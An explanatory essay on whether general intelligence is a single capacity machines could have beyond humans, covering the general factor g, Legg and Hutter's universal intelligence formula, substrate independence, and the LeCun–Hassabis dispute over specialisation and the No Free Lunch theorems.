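# Whether general intelligence is a single capacity that machines could have beyond human limits

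## What the question asks

General intelligence is the supposed capacity to perform well, or learn to, across many different tasks. Psychologists took up the term at the start of the twentieth century to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI researchers use it to describe a system they hope to build, one that can handle any task it is given, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether the term refers to one capacity, several separate ones, or only a pattern in test scores.

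The answer matters because the heads of AI companies now often claim that a machine could be "smarter than any human". In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that this would happen around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI had begun the year mostly less smart than "our smartest scientist" and was now mostly smarter, according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. On 22 November Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence, usually meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. He called it "unequivocal", according to the text at the top of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

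Musk was reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude and released it two days earlier. The communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib certified it about a day after its release, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the reply from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He told Musk that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and he called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".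 He and Musk disagree about what one achievement, however great, is evidence of, not about the proof itself.

### Three claims in one

"Smarter than any human" usually combines three claims. The first is that intelligence is general, meaning that a single capacity serves many tasks and a system with more of it does better at nearly all of them. The second is substrate independence, the claim that intelligence depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of, so silicon could work as well as nerve cells. The third is that more of this capacity is possible than any person has, and that engineers could build a system that has it.

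Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, relied on all three in a post written after the Riemann announcement. He wrote that the gaps left before models greatly surpass people in every field "are no longer intelligence" but plumbing, experimentation and know-how in particular domains (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). On this view, intelligence is one ingredient, separable from knowledge and equipment, and machines already have enough of it. Wang also warned that people would be unlikely to control an AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (NDTV, 2026, *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'*). A factor of 1,000 presupposes a scale with a zero and a unit, like the scale for length, and it is far from obvious that intelligence has one.

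A person can accept any one of the three claims and reject another. Someone may believe that humans have a single general capacity but that it depends on living tissue. Someone else may grant that machines could have the capacity but deny that any level of it above the human one is possible.

Someone can also reject generality and still expect machines to beat people at almost everything. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) take roughly this position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are specialised, good at what mattered for their survival, and that the field should aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people have no ability at all. The usual definitions of superintelligence also allow for superhuman machines without a single general capacity.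 In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is petitioning to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* sets out both definitions. They concern performance, so a large enough collection of specialised programs would satisfy them.

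The word "general" is also ambiguous. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions partly by whether a system must be able to do many tasks or be able to learn them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. A system with a very large number of ready-made skills might do well by Legg and Hutter's definition and badly by Chollet's. LeCun's complaint about driving also concerns learning efficiency, since he compared a 17-year-old's 20 hours of practice with billions of hours of training data. One reader replied that the 17-year-old already has 17 years of training, and the comparison does depend heavily on what counts as practice.

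### Two senses of "transferable"

People who call intelligence transferable may mean that it carries over from one task to another, or that it could move from a brain to a machine. Psychologists and AI researchers use the word transfer only for the first sense, an improvement on one task caused by learning another. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar, as when a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly, and far when they are not. It would be an example of far transfer if chess lessons raised a child's marks in arithmetic. Whether an ability could move from a brain to a machine is a question of substrate independence.

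Chess shows how different the two senses can be. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. This is very strong evidence that skill at chess does not require nerve cells. But an ordinary chess program cannot play draughts or plan a journey, and its victories are no evidence that skill at one thing brings skill at another.

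Suppose a careful trial found that children who study Latin get better at geometry. This would be far transfer, and it would interest anyone who thinks human intelligence is general, but nothing would follow about machines. Similarly, if a language model got better at legal reasoning after training on computer code, that would be transfer between tasks in a machine, but it would remain open whether the human ability works in the same way.

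### Tests, correlations and the general factor

Much of the evidence for a general capacity consists of correlations between tests. The scores below are invented examples for five people who took three tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, and picturing how a shape looks after it turns.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Turning shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| B | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 13 |
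| D | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other. In the table it is 0.84 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.85 between vocabulary and turning shapes, and 0.46 between arithmetic and turning shapes. These tendencies have exceptions. B beats A at arithmetic, and C is better at turning shapes than at arithmetic.

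When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found it in schoolchildren's marks in 1904, and later researchers have repeatedly found it too, usually with weaker correlations than those in this table. Because the columns rise and fall together, a single number for each person can summarise much of the table. Adding up the rows gives 46, 41, 35, 28 and 25, which ranks the five people in order from A to E. Factor analysis, a family of methods for explaining many correlated scores by a few underlying dimensions, refines this by giving more weight to the tests that correlate most strongly with the rest. The single dimension that summarises a positive manifold is called the general factor, or *g*. Factor analysis does not establish what caused the scores that *g* summarises.

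The same arithmetic works for machines, with AI systems in the rows instead of people and benchmarks in the columns. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One widely used example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition paper written for school students. Researchers can then check whether systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

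### Differences between people, the capacity of a species, and performance on a task

Adults in one country differ in height largely because they inherited different genes and partly because they ate differently as children. Explaining those differences fully would not explain why humans have bodies. People need skeletons to stand up, but because everyone has one, having a skeleton explains none of the differences in height.

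Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, make the corresponding point about *g*. They were answering the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who had described *g* as a mechanism inside each person that evolved to deal with unfamiliar problems, such as a bush fire near the camp or a river in flood. They object on logical grounds that *g* is a variable on which people differ, whereas a heart is something every healthy person has, so a physician could establish that hearts exist by examining a single body. They quote Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career defending *g*, to show that nobody could discover it by studying a single person. The invented table shows this. If every row but one is deleted, there is no correlation left to calculate. Adding ten points to every score, as if the whole species had improved, leaves all three correlations unchanged. A general factor therefore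 doesn't measure how capable people are as a species.

None of this rules out a single mechanism behind the scores. Borsboom and Dolan allow that such a mechanism might work better in some people than in others and so produce the differences in scores, just as differences between eyes make some people's sight sharper than others'. But someone would have to show that separately, and in their view nobody had.

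Performance on a task is different from both. In chess, Carlsen's rank among human players is an individual difference, nearly any child's ability to learn the game is a capacity of the species, and the moves in a particular game are a performance. Chess programs outperform every human but lack the child's capacity to learn one game after another. They also show that chess had a good deal of headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly.

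Altman's comparison with the smartest scientist places AI in a ranking of people. The Riemann proof is a performance, and it was a joint one. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. If a person had produced such a proof alone, we could reasonably expect them to be quick at many other things too, because abilities are correlated among people. A machine does not come from that population, so its abilities may be uneven, far above humans on some tasks and below them on others, which was LeCun's complaint. How uneven they are today is open to argument, and another of LeCun's readers objected that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

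### Four views and six points of dispute

There are four competing views of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter define it as a single capacity that any agent can have to a greater or lesser degree, whatever it is made of, and they regard human intelligence as far too limited to serve as the standard. LeCun holds that all intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputes this. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people already have the highest kind of generality because a human mind can in principle understand any explanation. A machine might then think faster or remember more, but its generality would not be of a higher kind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tied intelligence to having a body and a place in a human world. On a view like his, a machine with neither lacks something that more computation would not supply.

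Those who hold these views part on six points:

1. Whether the general factor in human test scores reflects a single capacity, or several processes that together produce the same pattern.
2. Whether AI systems show a general factor of their own and, if they do, whether it has anything to do with the human one.
3. Whether ability learned on one task carries over to unlike tasks, in people and in machines.
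4. Whether anyone can measure intelligence above the human range, where there are no human scores to compare with.
5. How much headroom there is above the best human performance, and on which tasks.
6. Whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems, would carry machines far past people or run into limits.

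## The view that general intelligence is one capacity that machines can have in greater degree

Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter, Demis Hassabis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky all treat intelligence as one thing, which people have in a modest amount and machines could have much more of. Their case begins with what human brains have achieved. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay written five years before his book of the same name, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance on Earth to the ingenuity of human brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. He says every invention and theory has required a human mind, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. People used the same brains to work out how to make bows, bridges and vaccines, which suggests that intelligence is general. If so, more of it should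 help with nearly everything.

Yudkowsky adds that a dull person and Einstein have nearly the same brain. People usually picture them at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but they would be almost side by side on a scale that also included a mouse and a chimpanzee. He argues that nothing suggests the scale stops just past Einstein. Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, argues from the theory of Turing machines that brains are general.

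Yudkowsky's argument assumes that mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject that assumption. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Such a system would be hard to place on a single scale without a rule for turning its uneven abilities into one number, such as the rule Legg and Hutter proposed.

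### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, appeared in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). Legg told a magazine, The World of Intelligence (2005), that human intelligence was one specific case of this wider concept. Two years later Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the definition into a formula:

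Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that looks at what has happened so far and chooses its next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, on condition that the rewards in each add up to no more than 1.
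- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

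Legg and Hutter give a game with two coins as one example of an environment. The agent guesses whether the next toss will show 0, 1 or 2 heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a number of tosses and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

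The sum needs weights because E contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally in a finite total. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would reward agents for the same preference.

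Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It earns nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is a complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and mostly repeats them, scores higher because it earns a little in almost every environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K in every case.

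Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on this scale. They thought it possible that a person would score no better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from the senses. No agent can score more than 1, so a machine "1000x smarter" than people, in Alexandr Wang's phrase, could exist on this measure only if people scored below 0.001.

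### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). There are infinitely many such machines, and an environment with a short description on one may have a long description on another. The invented example below has two agents and only three environments.

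| Environment | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | K and weight, first machine | K and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 (0.125) | 4 (0.0625) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 (0.03125) | 6 (0.015625) |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.256. The same sum for B gives 0.278, so B is more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.466 and B scores 0.364, so A is more intelligent. The agents are the same in both cases, and no environment's complexity differs by more than one bit between the two machines.

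A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the program needed for one machine to simulate the other. In the example that number is 1, so no weight can more than double or halve, and the switch could not have reversed a lead of more than four to one. B's lead was much smaller. Between real reference machines the number might be 100 bits, in which case a switch could reverse any lead that was not astronomically large.

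Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score on the intelligence measure Hutter helped to invent can depend almost entirely on how the environments are weighted. Suppose that in one environment, one opening action brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings nothing for ever. The measure's rules allow weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. Every agent that opens with the first action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that opens with the second, including AIXI if it happens to do so, scores below 0.001. Similar methods can bring any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

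Leike and Hutter also showed that for any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second. No such agent does at least as well as the other in every environment, so any ranking of them has to come from the weights.

Legg and Hutter saw part of this problem in 2007 and proposed allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly capable agents, and they reported that their ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their worst results are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily others could imitate them and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation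 to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for how those environments are weighted. Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, it would still be unclear why success in simple environments should count for more.

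Defenders of the view could count only environments that exist, such as laboratories, markets, courtrooms and games, rather than all possible ones. An agent that does nothing would score badly in those under any weighting, and a system that beat people in all of them could properly be called more capable. I think this gives Bostrom and Yudkowsky most of what they need. But someone would have to decide which environments matter and how much, and Legg and Hutter had hoped for a measure that did not depend on the interests of any culture or species.

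### Why the material might not matter

The formula places no limits on what an agent is made of, so it presupposes substrate independence. The philosophical argument for substrate independence goes back to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On this theory, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress and attempts to escape. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very unlike a mammal's. If different materials can play the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisability, then pain cannot simply be a particular arrangement of mammalian nerve cells.

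Putnam's argument makes it plausible that intelligence could exist in other materials, but it does not show that silicon is one of them. An argument about brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, tries to close that gap:

1. The brain is a physical system, and what a person says and does depends on physical processes in it.
2. A computer could simulate those processes in enough detail to respond as the brain would to the same signals.
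3. A system that responds to every problem as a person would performs as well as that person.
4. So a computer could perform as well as a person.

The argument for this view depends almost entirely on the claim that a computer could simulate the brain in enough detail, which is partly a question of what computers can do in principle. Legg and Hutter note that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law that a computer could not simulate given enough time. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, but there is no experimental evidence of such processes.

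The other part concerns how much of the brain's detail a machine would have to copy. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and a wiring diagram does not show how connections change as an animal learns. If the chemistry inside each cell mattered for intelligence, the argument would still hold in principle but would be of little use to engineers.

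The conclusion is about performance and leaves open whether the simulation would be conscious. Legg and Hutter take the same position on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They write that if the answers are just as good, it makes no practical difference whether anything in the room understands them.

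A person can accept substrate independence without judging intelligence by outward behaviour alone, although people often confuse the two ideas. Eryk Salvaggio, in *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Tech Policy Press), describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. But functionalists also care about how a system reaches its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human by looking up every reply in a huge table. A functionalist can deny that this machine is intelligent because its organisation is nothing like a mind's. Legg and Hutter cannot, and they accept that a lookup table would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments.

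Emulation would also produce only a human level of ability. David Chalmers uses it as the first step in a longer argument for an intelligence explosion, and others rely on the advantages of computer hardware over nerve cells. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated the brain's computing capacity and extrapolated processor speeds to predict when computers would match it. Such a forecast depends on substrate independence and on someone finding the right program.

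### Signs of a general learning mechanism in brains

Defenders of the single-capacity view think that much of the brain uses one general learning method. If the brain were instead a collection of unrelated devices, each shaped by evolution for one job, engineers might have to copy them one at a time.

Their best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into a relay station that normally carries signals from the ear. The part of the cortex that would have processed sound therefore received signals from the eye. In 2000, Sur's group reported that many cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. When light reached only the rewired side of the brain, the ferrets reacted to it as a sight rather than a sound. Leonardo Cohen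 and colleagues reported related evidence in people in 1997. Magnetic pulses that disrupted the visual cortex of people blind from an early age caused them to make errors in reading Braille.

These experiments show that a patch of cortex can learn to process a kind of signal it does not normally receive, but not that it can learn any task. The ferrets' rewired cortex was less orderly than normal visual cortex, and their vision through it was coarser. Seeing and hearing are also fairly similar, since both involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ. Planning a journey may require something different.

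Anatomists offer a second reason to expect a common method. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued in 1978 that all of the cortex probably performs the same basic operation, because it has much the same layers and columns of cells throughout. Areas would then differ mainly in their connections. However, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2008 that the number of nerve cells beneath a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species. Similar anatomy is also only indirect evidence of a common operation, because two circuit boards can look alike and do different things.

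People also do well at tasks they did not evolve to do. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last few centuries, so humans have not had time to evolve an organ for reading. Their ancestors did not need to solve equations or land aircraft to survive, either. Some more flexible ability must explain these skills. That ability may still have limits, since reading relies on much the same small region of the left hemisphere in nearly everyone who learns. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks this region was already suited to recognising shapes and that writing systems developed to fit it.

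This evidence supports the view that most of the species shares a flexible learning mechanism. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence comes in amounts, because it leaves unclear what having more of the mechanism would mean.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three ways a machine could have more intelligence than a human. One is a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, a year's thinking would take about 32 seconds. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, and according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, it might cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

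A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. Companies and scientific communities already work a little like this, and a machine version could have millions of members who share what they learn. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains this by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would presumably still not understand calculus, and a quality superintelligence might understand things equally far beyond us.

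Only quality superintelligence requires a greater amount of some capacity that people already have. A fast copy of an ordinary mind would have the same abilities as the original and more time to use them, and a collective could consist of specialists. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw on all of these possibilities in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and copy themselves and trade experiences. They add that being far better than people in only one or two of these respects might be enough for a decisive advantage.

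### Whether current models already have general intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, that large language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, or a mind that works like a human one, because that requirement would exclude other kinds of mind by definition.

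Chen and colleagues consider evidence at three levels. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in written conversation. Another group at their university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and they argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

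Some of their replies to objections are persuasive. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is a fair answer if intelligence means performance. But if it means efficiency in learning, as François Chollet proposes, the slower learner is less intelligent. They say little about why intelligence should mean performance.

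Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version on Marcus's website. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably do well on benchmarks, but deny that a high score entails general intelligence. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train their models on material that closely resembles the tests. A model can therefore score highly and still fail when conditions change a little.

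Their most useful evidence comes from comparing how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when the researchers had pointed out the uncertainty. This is a good reason to distrust matching scores. But a better test could detect this difference in behaviour, and Chen and colleagues could count it as evidence without changing their method.

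Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. They also discount models' proofs of certain open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of his problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. That reason would not apply to a problem that many mathematicians had tried to solve. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support, but Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by behaviour alone, an approach that Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to.

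Alfredo Vannacci raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026), which he sent to *Nature*. He argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. He would accept general intelligence in a machine only if its mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This standard seems too strict, because if brains are physical, their mechanisms also fully account for human behaviour, and people would fail it.

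In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they have brains like ours, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine. He is right that this background knowledge matters, but it matters less as the tasks become more varied and less like anything in the machine's training data.

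Chen and colleagues' definition also leaves open whether a single capacity underlies the performance. *Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to them, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to their question is partly yes and partly no. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans. They call it coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

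## The view that all intelligence is specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, argue that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, a position that Chen and colleagues set aside. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival and bad at most other things, and people rarely notice their own blind spots.

People usually call humans general either because an ordinary educated adult can plan a journey, recognise faces and reason about abstract questions, or because people can, with enough training, take up almost any work, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because anyone who counts only the tasks that humans can do or learn will find that humans can cover them all. By the same reasoning, bats would be general, since they can do everything that bats do, including navigating by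 echo, which people do badly.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it. LeCun makes the same point in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, where he notes that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Arithmetic shows the same imbalance. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications and some adding. That is far less computation than picking out a friend in a crowd, which nearly everyone can do, yet very few people can do the multiplication in their heads. We would expect this if evolution had shaped the brain for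 some tasks and not for others.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to learn to outdo humans at any task, including useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks rather than by long lists of tests, because the number of possible skills has no limit. Their definition is close to François Chollet's, but they don't want to call such a system general or use human performance as the standard.

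Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition has to describe something feasible, be consistent and allow researchers to assess progress. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every environment a computer could simulate. This seems unfair, since Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better case against OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They point out that testing for this would require an ever-growing list of jobs.

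Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure has a similar problem. A system may learn languages quickly and surgery slowly, so someone has to decide which tasks to time and how much each should count. They restrict the choice to useful tasks but don't specify what counts as useful.

How far the proposal gives up on generality is also debatable. Most people would call a system generally intelligent if it could quickly learn to beat humans at anything humans do. However, Goldfeder and colleagues do not expect a single mechanism to produce this adaptability. They describe the brain as "a system of systems" and think a machine would need several kinds of model working together.

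This view doesn't rule out superhuman machines. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial superintelligence" to "AGI" because the first term implies nothing about whether human intelligence is general. He thinks that language models are the wrong route to superintelligence and that researchers first need a few conceptual breakthroughs.

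### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence did not exist and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures how well an agent does across all computable environments. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean having an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from.

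They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people "suck" at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He has a point, because inventing a game is a different ability from playing it well. A general-purpose computer with very little memory would also play chess badly, so LeCun's example may show only that human intelligence is limited, not that it is specialised. The contrast between arithmetic and recognising faces is better evidence for LeCun's view.

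A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). This standard differs from being able to learn anything computable, because a machine could meet it and still share every human blind spot.

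LeCun and his co-authors answered Hassabis in their February paper. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but they say it would not matter if brains were. With finite memory, time and attention, a brain can represent only a vanishingly small share of all possible functions, where a function is any rule that assigns an output to each input.

A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can form 2^100 different pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A rule can sort these pictures into two groups, such as those that contain a letter A and those that don't. Storing an arbitrary rule of this kind takes one bit per picture, or about 1.3 × 10^30 bits. A human brain has perhaps 10^15 connections between nerve cells. Even if each could store 100 bits, the brain would need about 13 trillion times more memory to store one such rule.

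The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to machines. All the computers in the world could not store an arbitrary rule for these pictures, so the argument gives no reason to think that humans are more specialised than a machine would be. Almost all of these rules are also just long lists of answers with no pattern. The rules that people want to learn, such as "contains a letter A", are the rare exceptions.

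### The No Free Lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Wolpert and Macready studied algorithms that search for the best of a finite set of options by trying them one at a time, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape by measuring the height at one place after another. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that repeated tries of the same option don't count. An algorithm that climbs uphill does no better on average than one that walks downhill or picks places at random. If it beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on others.

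Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples, and a small case of it is easy to check. Suppose three points are each labelled true (T) or false (F), which gives eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of points 1 and 2 and must predict that of point 3. The table compares a learner that always repeats the label of point 2 with one that always predicts the opposite.

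| Labels seen | Labellings that fit | "Repeat" is right if the labelling is | "Opposite" is right if the labelling is |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T | TTT, TTF | TTT | TTF |
| T, F | TFT, TFF | TFF | TFT |
| F, T | FTT, FTF | FTT | FTF |
| F, F | FFT, FFF | FFF | FFT |

Whatever labels the learner sees on the first two points, two labellings fit them, one with T on the third point and one with F, so any prediction is right for only one of them. Every learner that makes definite predictions, including those in the table, is therefore right for four of the eight labellings, no matter how clever it is. A learner that guesses at random also averages 50%.

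*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general version of this count. If there are n points and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m points, then k^(n−m) labellings still fit. Exactly 1/k of them give a given unseen point any particular label. If all the labellings were equally likely at the start, the learner has learned nothing about the unseen points.

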